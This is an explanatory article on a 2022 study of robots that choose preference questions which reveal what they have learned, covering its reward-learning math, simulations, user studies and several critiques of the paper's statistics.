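# Robot questions that show what the robot has learned: the 2022 study by Soheil Habibian, Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey

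## How robots learn preferences by asking, and what their questions suggest

In active preference-based learning, a robot finds out how a person wants a job done by showing them two ways of doing it. The person picks the better one, and the robot adjusts its estimate of what they want before asking again. Most research on the method has looked for the questions from which the robot learns most. In *Here's What I've Learned*, published in ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction in September 2022, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey looked at what the person learns about the robot from its questions. All three worked in the Department of Mechanical Engineering at Virginia Tech, where their group publishes its code as VT-Collab.

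Their running example is a robot arm that puts away dishes. The person wants the arm to carry the dishes close to the table, so that they won't break if they fall, and to stack them. From earlier answers, the robot has learned where to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them. So it shows the person two complete motions, or trajectories. In one, the arm stays low and stacks the dishes. In the other, it stays high the whole way and never comes down to stack them. The person's choice gives the robot information about height. But the two motions also differ in stacking, so someone watching could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot is still confused about where the dishes go.

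Habibian and colleagues argue that people treat a robot's questions as evidence of what it has and hasn't learned, and that the robot should choose its questions with this in mind. They call the question above informative, since it helps only the robot learn. A revealing question helps only the person understand what the robot has learned. In the dish example, both motions stack the dishes, but one carries them low then high and the other high then low. The person can see that the robot has learned to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Because the two motions have the same average height, the robot learns nothing from the person's choice. The paper proposes a method that scores each question on both counts. For the dishes, it would pair a motion that stays low and stacks with one that starts high and then comes down to stack. The authors expect this method to help people tell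 when the robot is ready to work alone and aim further teaching at whatever it still hasn't grasped.

### Learning from comparisons

Instead of asking questions, a robot can learn from a person demonstrating the task. But guiding a robot arm by hand means coordinating many joints at once, and people don't always demonstrate what they want. For example, they prefer autonomous cars to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the effort involved in the two methods, using a standard workload questionnaire and two separate groups of 12 people. Those who physically guided an arm rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, against 3.8 for those who answered comparison questions. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant.

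Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. A robot that chooses its questions poorly will therefore need many comparisons.

To learn from an answer, the robot needs a way to score trajectories. It starts from features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the height of the arm or the distance between the dishes and the place where they belong. A reward function turns the features into a score:

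R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ), with ‖θ‖ = 1

Here ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and θ is a list of preference weights, one for each feature. The dot means the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A person who wants the dishes low has a negative weight on height, so higher trajectories score worse. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so the model can fix the length of θ at 1. The robot knows the features from the start and has to learn the person's true weights, θ*. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the robot can't learn it from questions of this kind.

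The robot never holds a single estimate of θ*. It holds a belief, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(answer | question, θ) × old belief in θ

When the person answers, the robot assigns more probability to weights that make that answer likely and less to the others. The robot "knows" where to stack the dishes when nearly all the probability is on weights that lead to the same stacking behaviour.

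The update needs a model of how people answer. In the simulations of Habibian and colleagues, a person can pick either trajectory or say "I don't know", with these probabilities:

P(ξ₁) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(1 + R₂))

P("I don't know") = P(ξ₁) × P(ξ₂) × (e² − 1)

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two trajectories, and P(ξ₂) follows the same pattern as P(ξ₁) with the rewards swapped. If the two rewards are equal, they cancel, and the person picks each trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. "I don't know" has probability 0.27² × (e² − 1), or about 0.46. As the gap in reward widens, the probability of picking the better trajectory rises slowly, and it becomes the likeliest answer only when its reward is about 0.68 higher. With weights of length 1, this describes a fairly noisy person. An "I don't know" is still useful because it shifts the robot's belief toward weights that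 give the two trajectories similar rewards.

### Choosing the question

The usual measure of a good question is information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about θ* once the person has answered. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H, which measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads its probability. A fair coin has one bit. For a question Q, an answer q and a current belief b, the information gain is

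I(θ*; q | Q, b) = H(θ* | Q, b) − E_q[ H(θ* | q, Q, b) ]

The first term is the entropy before the answer. To compute the second, the robot works out how likely each possible answer is, updates its belief as if it had received that answer, and measures the entropy that remains. It then averages the remaining entropy over the answers, weighted by their likelihood. The robot does this for every question on a list and asks the one with the largest gain. Habibian and colleagues build the list beforehand by adding random noise to a starting trajectory and pairing up the resulting trajectories.

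Information gain replaced an older measure. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had their system choose the question that would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. Two years later, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that if a person must pick one of two options, a question that shows the same trajectory twice scores 1/2 on expected volume removed, the highest possible score, even though the answer is worthless. Nearly identical options also cause trouble. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, will split the range in the middle and ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference hardly anyone could notice.

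Information gain avoids this, and a rearrangement of the formula shows why:

I = H(q | Q) − E_θ[ H(q | θ, Q) ]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights that person might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. A question that offers identical trajectories scores zero. This method improves on volume removal while requiring computation of the same order.

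Bıyık and colleagues tested the two measures on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four. When the simulated people had to choose one of the two options, they gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain, depending on the task, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Real participants (15 with simulated tasks, 12 with a physical Fetch robot) also rated the information-gain questions as easier. The answer model in the 2022 paper comes from this work, which Losey also co-wrote. It includes an "About Equal" option, which depends on the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. Setting that difference to 1 gives the formulas above.

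Researchers still use the measure. Zhou and Biyik call it the state of the art for reward models with few parameters, though Biyik led the 2019 paper and so isn't a neutral judge. Merker and colleagues select questions with the 2019 formula, and *CRED* (2026), a method that also varies the robot's environment, uses it because it directly measures the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Alternatives include measures based on regret. For neural networks, where the full calculation takes a lot of computation, a popular substitute is to train several reward models and ask about the pair of trajectories on which they disagree most.

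So by 2019 the field had a measure that took account of how people answer. It took no account of what people infer from the question. Some invented numbers for the dish example show the gap. Suppose the robot has settled on a weight of −0.8 for stacking distance and thinks the weight on height is either −0.6 or +0.6, with equal odds. That leaves one bit of uncertainty. Let average height run from 0 (low all the way) to 1 (high all the way), and let stacking distance be 0 for stacked dishes and 1 for unstacked ones. The answer model above then gives these gains:

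| Question | First motion | Second motion | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | low, stacks | high throughout, doesn't stack | 0.069 bits |
| Combined | low, stacks | high for half the way, then stacks | 0.018 bits |
| Revealing | low then high, stacks | high then low, stacks | 0 bits |

The informative question yields the most information because its two motions differ most in height. If an arm could stay high and still stack the dishes, the gain would be 0.071 bits, so botching the stacking barely lowers the informative question's gain. A robot that maximises information gain therefore has almost no reason to avoid it. Judging by these numbers, the conflict need not be severe, because an arm that stayed high until the last moment and then came down to stack would collect most of the available information without misleading anyone. How much information a robot must give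 up to be understood depends on the motions available to it.

Bıyık and colleagues had a similar idea for a different reason. They let the robot subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and one penalty they tried favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in a single feature. In the dish example, it would count against a question that varies height and stacking together. They introduced it to make questions easier to interpret and answer, and didn't consider what the person might conclude about the robot.

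### The view that questions are transparent already

In 2010, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz took a more optimistic view in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, describing active learning as "inherently transparent". An active learner asks about the cases it is least sure of, so each question reveals a gap in its model. If they are right, a robot that asks good questions for its own learning will also keep its teacher informed, without further effort.

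They tried the idea on Simon, a humanoid robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology that learned names such as "house" and "snowman" for pairs of coloured paper shapes. Simon kept track of every definition that best fitted the examples so far and asked about an arrangement on which those definitions disagreed most. Simon couldn't speak, so to ask "can we put the small red circle here?" it pointed at a spot, looked toward the small circles and lit up its ears in red.

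Nine people took part in the pilot study, and seven of them saw these gestures. Five of the seven didn't recognise them as questions. They gathered that Simon wanted more examples, but not which ones, and at least one thought the red ears meant the robot was angry. These five took about 32 minutes on average to teach the four names. The two who understood the questions took about 20 minutes, and Simon's accuracy with them was nearly 94%. Simon asked the remaining two participants nothing and only nodded or shook its head when they tested it; they took about 25 minutes. With groups this small, none of the differences was statistically significant, and Chao and colleagues presented them only as observations.

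The pilot is weak evidence for either side, because the communication mostly failed before anyone could draw a conclusion from a question. A robot that plays two motions and asks for a favourite doesn't have that problem. Chao and colleagues and Habibian and colleagues agree that queries can tell a teacher something about the learner, but they disagree about whether queries do so "inherently". In the dish example, the teacher would learn something false, because the question shows a difference in a feature the robot is already sure about. An efficient query must vary something the robot is unsure of, but it can vary other things as well, and the person has no way to tell which difference matters.

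Habibian and colleagues don't address this argument directly. Their 53 references include a 2012 paper by Cakmak and Thomaz on robots that ask good questions, but not the 2010 paper. That is a pity, because the pilot also revealed the problem Habibian's group set out to solve. Only one participant, who went along with all of Simon's queries, correctly judged how well it had learned. For everyone else, Chao and colleagues found no correlation between perceived and actual learning. Some people rated a symbol "50% complete" when Simon had already learned it perfectly.

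### Legible motion

The idea also draws on research into how people interpret a robot's movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that earlier work had tended to conflate. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

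A robot's most predictable motion may not be the one that shows its goal most clearly. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object with a red one nearby. The direct path is the predictable one, but for a while it could lead to either object. A path that bends away from the red object is less expected but makes the goal much clearer. The robot plans such a path by assuming that the observer reasons by Bayes' rule, so that the probability of a goal given the motion so far is proportional to the probability of that motion given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. In this model, a motion becomes exponentially less likely as it becomes less efficient. The robot then bends its path to raise the probability of the correct goal. Too much exaggeration confused people in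 user studies, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a path may stray from the expected one.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, extended the approach from a single goal to a robot's whole objective. Their robot picks example behaviours that let people work out its objective and anticipate what it will do in new situations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, applied legible motion to robot arms that share control with a user. The arm's movement shows which object it predicts the user wants, and the user can let go of the joystick or correct the arm.

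Habibian and colleagues cite the 2013 paper and the work on communicating objectives, and apply the same reasoning to questions. A question consists of motions, so a person who infers intentions from one motion will presumably infer something from a pair of them. Their problem is harder because the robot has to convey an unfinished estimate, including the parts it is unsure of, and its motions must also get a useful answer from the person watching. The earlier robots only had to show a definite goal or objective.

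## The model of what a person infers, and its simulated tests

The robot's belief about the weights is an unfinished estimate, and nobody could infer all of it from two arm motions. Habibian and colleagues therefore reduce the belief to a short list of numbers and assume a rule by which people guess those numbers from the questions they see. The robot then looks for questions that, under this rule, would lead people to guess correctly.

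### Summarising what the robot has learned

The list describes the robot's behaviour and not its weights. For any weights θ, the robot can find the trajectory that scores best:

ξ_θ = the trajectory ξ with the highest R(ξ, θ)

Since the robot considers many possible values of θ, it also has many possible best trajectories. The learning summary, z*, holds the average and the spread (the standard deviation) of their features:

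μ = E[ f(ξ_θ) ], σ² = Var[ f(ξ_θ) ], z* = (μ, σ)

Here θ follows the robot's current belief. With d features, z* contains 2d numbers, an average and a spread for each feature. The averages describe what the robot would do if someone put it to work now, and the spreads show which features it is unsure about. A robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them might have an average of 0 and a spread of 0 for stacking distance, and an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for height.

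A person watching the robot mostly cares what it will do, so it makes sense to ignore differences in weights that don't change the behaviour. But the average can describe a motion the robot would never choose. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the best height is usually the lowest or the highest the arm can reach. If the two are equally likely to be best, the average is 0.5, but the robot wouldn't carry the dishes at that height. The method also works with other summaries, such as the mean and standard deviation of the weights.

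### What the person concludes

The person can't see z* but has a belief about it, b_H(z), which in principle depends on every question and answer so far. Habibian and colleagues simplify this with two assumptions: the person considers only the last k questions, and treats the robot's learning as fixed while it asks them. They cite research in economics, game theory and human-robot collaboration in which people respond mainly to a partner's recent actions. Bayes' rule then gives

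b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

where Q₁ to Q_k are the last k questions and P(z) is what the person expected beforehand. The person's own answers drop out, because learning that stays fixed can't respond to them. So someone who has just picked the low motion three times in a row gives the robot no credit for having taken the hint.

The model still needs the probability that a robot with summary z would ask question Q:

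P(Q | z) ∝ exp( −‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖² )

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features across the trajectories in the question. With two trajectories, the mean is the midpoint between their features and the standard deviation is half the gap. The expression inside the bars is the difference between these numbers and z, and the model squares each difference and adds up the squares. Under this model, people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned, and they take a feature that differs between the two trajectories as one the robot is unsure of.

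The authors chose the formula to match this intuition and didn't fit it to data, though they later tested it on real people. It has no setting for how strongly a mismatch counts, so its predictions depend on the units of the features. Measuring height in decimetres instead of metres makes every difference in height 10 times larger and its square 100 times larger. In the model, the same person would then draw much firmer conclusions from the same question.

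A revealing question is the one on the robot's list that most increases the person's belief in the truth:

Q_reveal = the question Q with the highest b_H(z*)

### An example with numbers

The paper doesn't work through a case, but the dish example lends itself to one. Write each motion as (stacking distance, height) and each summary as the two averages followed by the two spreads. Suppose the person considers two summaries equally likely:

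- "unsure of height only": (0, 0.5; 0, 0.3), which is the truth
- "unsure of both": (0.4, 0.5; 0.4, 0.3)

The robot shows a low motion that stacks the dishes, (0, 0.1), and a high one that doesn't, (0.8, 0.9). The midpoints are (0.4, 0.5) and the half-gaps are (0.4, 0.4). The squared distance from "unsure of height only" is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.33, and from "unsure of both" it is 0.01. If both summaries have the same constant of proportionality, the likelihoods are exp(−0.33) ≈ 0.72 and exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. The person's belief in the truth falls from 0.50 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.99) ≈ 0.42 after this question, and to 0.28 after three such questions.

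If the robot instead shows two motions that both stack the dishes, at heights 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches "unsure of height only" exactly and is 0.32 away from "unsure of both". Belief in the truth rises to 0.58 after one question and 0.72 after three.

The paper's verbal example of a revealing question, low then high against high then low, fares worse. Both motions have the same average height, so if that is the feature, the half-gap in height is zero. Under the formula, that is a sign that the robot is certain about height. If the example gains a third summary, "sure of both" at (0, 0.5; 0, 0), and all three start equally likely, the person's belief after this question is 0.39 in "sure of both" and 0.35 in the truth. With heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the truth leads by 0.38 to 0.35.

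A real person might see an arm wandering up and down and conclude that the robot is unsure about height. The formula can't represent that, because it reduces each motion to one number per feature. When stacking is the same in both motions, the robot learns nothing about height only if their heights are the same too. In that case, the formula treats the robot as sure about height. A question that reveals doubt about height must therefore also give the robot some information about it, so the two aims conflict less in the mathematics than in the verbal example.

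The formula can favour exaggeration, as in the work on legible motion. In the same three-way comparison, heights of 0 and 1 raise belief in the truth to 0.39, slightly more than the heights that match it exactly, because 0 and 1 are further from "sure of both".

### Weighing the two aims

The combined method adds the person's belief in the correct summary to the information gain:

Q = the question with the highest I(θ*; q | Q, b) + λ × b_H(z*)

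The designer sets λ, which is zero or more. At zero the robot asks informative questions, and as λ grows very large it asks purely revealing ones.

To see how this works in the dish example, take the belief about weights used earlier, settled on stacking and evenly split on height. It fits the summary only roughly, but it's close enough to illustrate the calculation. With just the two original summaries, the scores are:

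| Question | Information gain | Belief in the truth | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the low motion stacks | 0.046 bits | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Both motions stack | 0.026 bits | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The robot prefers the clearer question whenever λ is above about 0.12. That threshold depends on the scale of the features and on how many summaries the person considers, since each extra summary leaves less belief for the others. The score also adds a number of bits to a probability, and the two have no common unit. So a value of λ that suits one task may not suit another.

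### Why the questions become revealing

Habibian and colleagues prove that, with the combined score, the robot's questions converge toward revealing ones if the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent with those preferences.

The proof assumes that the person always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Information gain is then monotone, meaning that more answers never reduce the total, and submodular. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) defines submodularity as diminishing returns, where adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Habibian and colleagues conclude from these two properties that the gain from each further question shrinks to zero. The questions then differ only in λ × b_H(z*), so the robot asks the most revealing one.

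This argument has a gap. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), which also uses information gain to choose questions, explains that the guarantee based on diminishing returns holds if the robot fixes all its questions in advance, but not if it chooses each one after hearing the previous answers. A surprising answer can make a later question more informative. Suppose a robot gives 98% probability to one set of weights and 1% to each of two others. A question that only reveals whether a particular one of the unlikely sets is correct would give about 0.08 bits of information on average. If the person's next answer rules out the most likely set, that same question would give a full bit.

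The conclusion still holds, by a simpler argument, when answers are exact and the robot treats them as exact. Repeating a question then teaches the robot nothing, and its list of questions is finite, so it can ask only a limited number of informative questions. After that, every question it picks has an information gain of zero. The robot can pick such a question only if no other question on the list is more revealing.

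Neither argument shows that the robot has learned what the person wants by this point. With a large λ, it could settle on questions that reveal what it has learned while other questions could still teach it something. The result also gives no rate. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) cite a proof that, when answers are exact, always picking the test with the largest immediate gain has an expected cost of at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For noisy answers, they constructed cases with n hypotheses in which picking tests by information gain costs on the order of n/log n times the minimum. These are worst cases, but the simulated people in the 2022 study do give noisy answers, so the proposition doesn't strictly cover them.

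Habibian and colleagues acknowledge that a confident robot may still be wrong, because the person answered some questions incorrectly or has since changed their mind. They treat this as a reason to keep asking revealing questions. A fully certain robot would show exactly the behaviour it had learned, so the person could spot the mistake. But with no spread left in z*, the two motions would be the same on every feature, and the robot would learn nothing from the person's choice. The person would need some other way to correct it.

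### Testing the method on simulated people

The simulations cover two settings, each with 100 simulated people whose preferences the authors drew at random. In one, a robot arm learns how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In the other, a car learns how fast to drive, how far to stay from obstacles and how close to stay to the centre of the lane. Each person answers 20 questions. The authors compared questions chosen by the combined method, with λ = 1 and k = 3, with informative, revealing and random questions.

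They measured three things. Human error is the gap between z* and what the person thinks the robot has learned, though the paper gives no formula for it. Regret is the reward lost by following the robot's belief:

regret = E[ R(ξ_θ*, θ*) − R(ξ_θ, θ*) ]

with θ drawn from that belief. Difficulty is the share of questions that people answer with "I don't know". The paper plots the results for both settings but prints figures only for the arm, after the last question:

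| Questions | Human error | Regret | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Informative | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 0.33 |

The combined method came close to the best result on both human error and regret. Its human error was about half that of the informative method and not significantly different from that of the revealing one (p = .328). Informative questions left people no better informed than random ones (p = .195).

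The figures for human error are weaker evidence than they look, because Habibian and colleagues worked out what each simulated person concluded using the same formula that the revealing and combined methods try to maximise. The simulated people therefore interpreted every question exactly as these methods expected, which partly explains the methods' low human error.

The poor result for informative questions depends on the formula too. The simulated person assumes that questions resemble the learned behaviour, but a robot that maximises information gain doesn't choose them that way. Someone who knew that the robot was asking about whatever it was least sure of might learn much more from the same questions. Chao and colleagues meant roughly this when they called active learning transparent.

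The regret figures are more useful. They show that the combined method, which gives weight to being understood, still learned as well as the method that maximises information alone. The inference formula doesn't guarantee this result. By the end, the differences in regret were small in practical terms. In a later study with a real arm, the authors counted a robot as having learned the person's preferences once its regret fell below 0.2. If the scales are comparable, even the robot that asked random questions was well below that threshold after 20 questions. The main advantage of the informative and combined methods was that they reached it sooner.

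The paper also describes the combined method's questions as slightly easier to answer than the informative method's, but the numbers it gives don't support this. On the last question, 33% of simulated people said "I don't know" with the combined method and 30% with the informative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .642). The claim may hold for earlier questions, which the paper plots without giving numbers. The result would have been notable because Bıyık and colleagues had shown that information gain already favours questions people can answer confidently.

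### Choosing λ and k

In a second set of simulations with the arm, the authors varied λ while keeping k at 3. They tested 0.5 as well but printed no averages for it:

| λ | Human error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.346 | 0.019 |

Regret rises with λ until it reaches the level of purely revealing questions. Human error falls as λ goes from 1 to 10, then levels off. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1, but on these figures λ = 10 looks at least as good, because it lowers human error by about 16% and still keeps regret below 0.01.

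They then held λ at 1 and varied k, the number of recent questions the person takes into account. When people considered only the latest question, human error stayed flat. The average error was 0.358 with three questions, 0.288 with five, 0.258 with ten and 0.300 with all twenty. The slight rise at twenty is probably because early questions reflect what the robot knew before it had learned much. The authors recommend a k of at least 3 and call the method "largely invariant" to the choice. Three does seem to be enough for the method to work, but raising k from three to ten cut human error by more than a quarter.

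In this part of the paper, the text lists k = 4 among the values tested, but the table has k = 5. The same settings, λ = 1 and k = 3, give a human error of 0.390 in one row and 0.358 in another. The difference could be chance variation between two runs, but it's larger than the gap between the revealing and combined methods in the main comparison.

The overall test for an effect of k can't be right as printed either. The paper reports F(4, 396) = 1.09 with p < .001, but that F gives a p of about .36. The error is almost certainly in the F, because treating the four printed averages as separate groups of 100 gives an F of about 20. The amount people remember therefore clearly mattered in the simulations.

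## Four studies with people

The simulated people interpreted every question using the paper's own formula, but real people might not. Habibian and colleagues therefore ran two online surveys, in which people watched videos of the robot asking questions and judged how sure it was, and then two in-person studies, in which people taught a real robot arm.

### Judging a robot by its questions

For the first survey, the authors recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read an explanation of the three features in the arm task from the simulations (height, ball and bowl) and answered questions to check that they had understood it. They then watched videos of the robot asking six sets of three questions. In half the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and the ball.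 Participants weren't told which sets were which. After each set, they rated how well the robot understood each feature, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

| Feature | Robot unsure about height only | Robot unsure about height and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 2.71 | 2.22 |
| Ball | 4.67 | 2.17 |
| Bowl | 4.15 | 3.57 |

The paper doesn't print the 2.71 or the 3.57, but they follow from the differences it reports. In both conditions, people gave lower ratings to the features the robot was unsure about than to those it had learned (p < .001). The clearest example is the ball, whose rating fell by 2.5 points when the robot became unsure about it.

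The bowl's rating also fell, by about 0.6, although the robot was confident about the bowl in both conditions. People's doubts about the other two features may have affected how they rated the bowl. Or the questions may have caused the drop. The robot has to choose from a list of randomly generated motions, and two motions that differ in height and distance from the ball may also end in slightly different places. The paper's sample question has this flaw, with one motion ending directly above the bowl and the other a bit to the left.

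This survey used only revealing questions. Habibian and colleagues reasoned that if people couldn't interpret these, they were unlikely to learn anything from more ambiguous ones. That makes sense as a first test, but it can't show that informative questions mislead anyone. It also doesn't test the formula in any detail, since any rule by which people take variation as a sign of doubt would predict the same pattern. The rating form made the task easier by naming the three features to look for, a list that someone teaching a robot at home wouldn't have.

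### All preferences at once or one at a time

The stray difference at the bowl made the authors wonder whether people take in a whole question or focus on one part of it. In a follow-up survey with 50 participants, the robot was unsure about height and the ball. It either varied both in the same question or varied one per question. The average ratings were:

| Feature | All at once | One at a time |
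|---|---|---|
| Height (unsure) | 2.48 | 2.22 |
| Ball (unsure) | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| Bowl (learned) | 3.38 | 3.66 |

The type of question had no statistically significant effect (F(1, 49) = 0.20, p = .66). Habibian and colleagues concluded from this that people interpreted the all-at-once questions "just as well".

A non-significant result doesn't support that conclusion. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, it can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the study had too few people or too much noise to detect it. Researchers can use an equivalence test to tell these apart. They first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. They can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside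 the chosen limits. Lakens had already provided a spreadsheet and software for this in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), so the method was available to Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey.

The published figures allow a rough version of the test. Across the three features, ratings averaged 2.68 for all-at-once questions and 2.74 for one-at-a-time questions. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.17 to 0.29. If a third of a point on a five-point scale is too little to matter, the two averages are equivalent.

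The gap between the bowl's rating and the other two is a better measure than the average, because someone who understood the robot better would rate the bowl higher and height and the ball lower, and these changes would largely cancel out in the average. The gap was 1.05 points with all-at-once questions and 1.38 with one-at-a-time questions, so people separated the learned feature from the others somewhat better when the robot varied one thing at a time. The individual ratings were spread out enough that this difference could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't test it, so whether the two kinds of question are equally clear remains open. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey expect the all-at-once approach to break down as the number of preferences grows.

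### Teaching a real arm

In the first in-person study, ten people taught a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, to stack dishes, mark a target on a table and sort objects onto shelves. Each person did every task twice, once with informative questions and once with the combined method, without being told which was which. Half started with the informative questions. The robot asked eight questions each time, chosen from a list of 100 to 200, so each person answered 48 questions and watched 96 motions.

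After the questions, participants rated the robot on a seven-point scale. The robot then played back the motion it had learned, and they rated how well it matched what they wanted. Each score in the table combines two statements, one favourable and one unfavourable:

| What participants rated | Informative | Combined | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 | < .01 |
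| Questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 | < .01 |
| Robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | < .01 |
| Learned behaviour matched preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | .233 |

The largest difference is in what the method was designed to improve. The result for ease is more surprising, because the simulated people said "I don't know" about as often with both methods. Their answers depended only on the gap in reward between two motions, whereas real people may also find a question easier when the motions differ in fewer ways.

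A fifth score, for whether the robot improved over time, was too inconsistent to analyse. It combined "The robot learned from my answers and improved" with "The robot kept asking things I thought it already knew". The authors suggest that people interpreted these statements differently. But people could reasonably agree with both statements about a robot using the combined method, since it learns and then deliberately keeps showing what it has learned. The second statement would have been a good measure of whether this annoys people, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

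In discussing their survey, Habibian and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Schrum, Johnson and colleagues. *Four Years in Review* recommends at least four statements for each attitude a researcher wants to measure, because errors in individual answers then tend to average out. The robot survey used two per attitude. Schrum and colleagues also found that only 3 of 110 papers from the field's main conference had both designed and tested such scales properly.

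### Whether the robot learned as quickly

The authors conclude from the last row of the table that the combined method learned "as efficiently" as the informative one, but they had no direct measure of this. They couldn't calculate regret because nobody recorded the participants' own preferences as numbers, so they relied on ratings of the final motion. Those ratings were collected only once, after eight questions, so they can't show which robot learned faster.

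The p-value of .233 doesn't show that the final motions were equally good, for the same reason as in the follow-up survey. However, the average favours the combined method, and the main question here is whether that method could be much worse. The published figures give a 90% confidence interval from 0.2 points worse to 1.1 points better, which would suggest that it isn't. But the paper's calculation treats the ten participants as if they were many more people, so the true interval is probably wider.

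The authors also measured how closely each question resembled the behaviour the robot ended up learning. They call this convergence:

convergence = ‖f(ξ*) − f(ξ₁)‖ + ‖f(ξ*) − f(ξ₂)‖

Here ξ* is the best motion under the reward function the robot learned from the person's answers, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two motions in the question. The formula adds up how far each motion's features are from those of ξ*. A value of zero means both motions match the learned behaviour on every feature.

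With the combined method, convergence fell over the eight questions in all three tasks, while informative questions often stayed far from what the robot had learned. The fall matches the paper's proposition about increasingly revealing questions and shows that the method behaves as intended with a real arm and real answers. It is weak evidence of what people understood, because the combined score directly rewards questions that resemble the learned behaviour.

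Low convergence can even be a bad sign. A robot that was still unsure how high to carry the dishes could score a perfect zero by showing its current best motion twice, which would make it look sure about the height.

### Noticing what the robot hasn't learned

People in the first in-person study said the combined questions revealed more, but nobody checked whether those participants had drawn the right conclusions. To test this, the researchers recruited ten new people for a modified sorting task. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or back, but the researchers prevented it from ever learning which cup. After 12 questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, from 1 (never learned it) to 7 (fully understood it).

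This is a good test because the authors knew the right answer about the cup. According to the text and graph, people who saw the combined questions recognised that the robot hadn't learned which cup to take but had learned the other two preferences, rating the shelf 6.05 and the position 6.60. With informative questions, those ratings were 4.50 and 4.15, close to the middle of the scale.

The appendix contradicts the text about the cup. Its table gives average ratings of 4.45 for the informative method and 6.75 for the combined one, which would mean that people were almost certain the robot had learned what it was blocked from learning. The row is almost certainly a copying mistake, because all its averages, standard deviations and test statistics are identical to those in the row for how interpretable the robot was. The graph is more trustworthy than the table, but the study's most important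 result still has no reliable printed average or test.

The ratings show that informative questions are hard to interpret, but not that they mislead people in a consistent direction. Habibian and colleagues make the stronger claim that these questions "misled" people about every preference. In the dish example, a misleading question gives the viewer a false belief, whereas an average rating near the middle of the scale suggests that people didn't know what to think. The informative ratings also had standard deviations of about 2 points, so some participants probably thought the robot had learned a preference while others thought it hadn't.

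### Deciding when to stop teaching

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, this time with no limit on what it could learn. At each question, they could stop and deploy the robot, and they could answer at most 12 questions. The authors counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which typically took two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but with informative questions they answered all 12 and never chose to deploy the robot.

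This is probably the most persuasive result in the paper, because it measures what people did and the difference is large. The informative robot took up about twice as much of their time, although it had been ready for most of that time. The paper reports no statistical test, but if all ten people stopped earlier with the combined method, as its description suggests, a result this one-sided would happen by chance about 1 time in 500.

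It is less clear how the authors knew when the robot was ready. Calculating regret requires the person's true preferences, which the authors said they didn't have in the earlier in-person study, and they don't explain what they used here. They may have used the robot's own final estimate, in which case low regret would mean only that further answers no longer changed what the robot had learned. They do report that one participant's preferences changed several times, which made it unclear when that robot was ready. They also chose the threshold of 0.2, and the robot would have counted as ready later under a stricter one.

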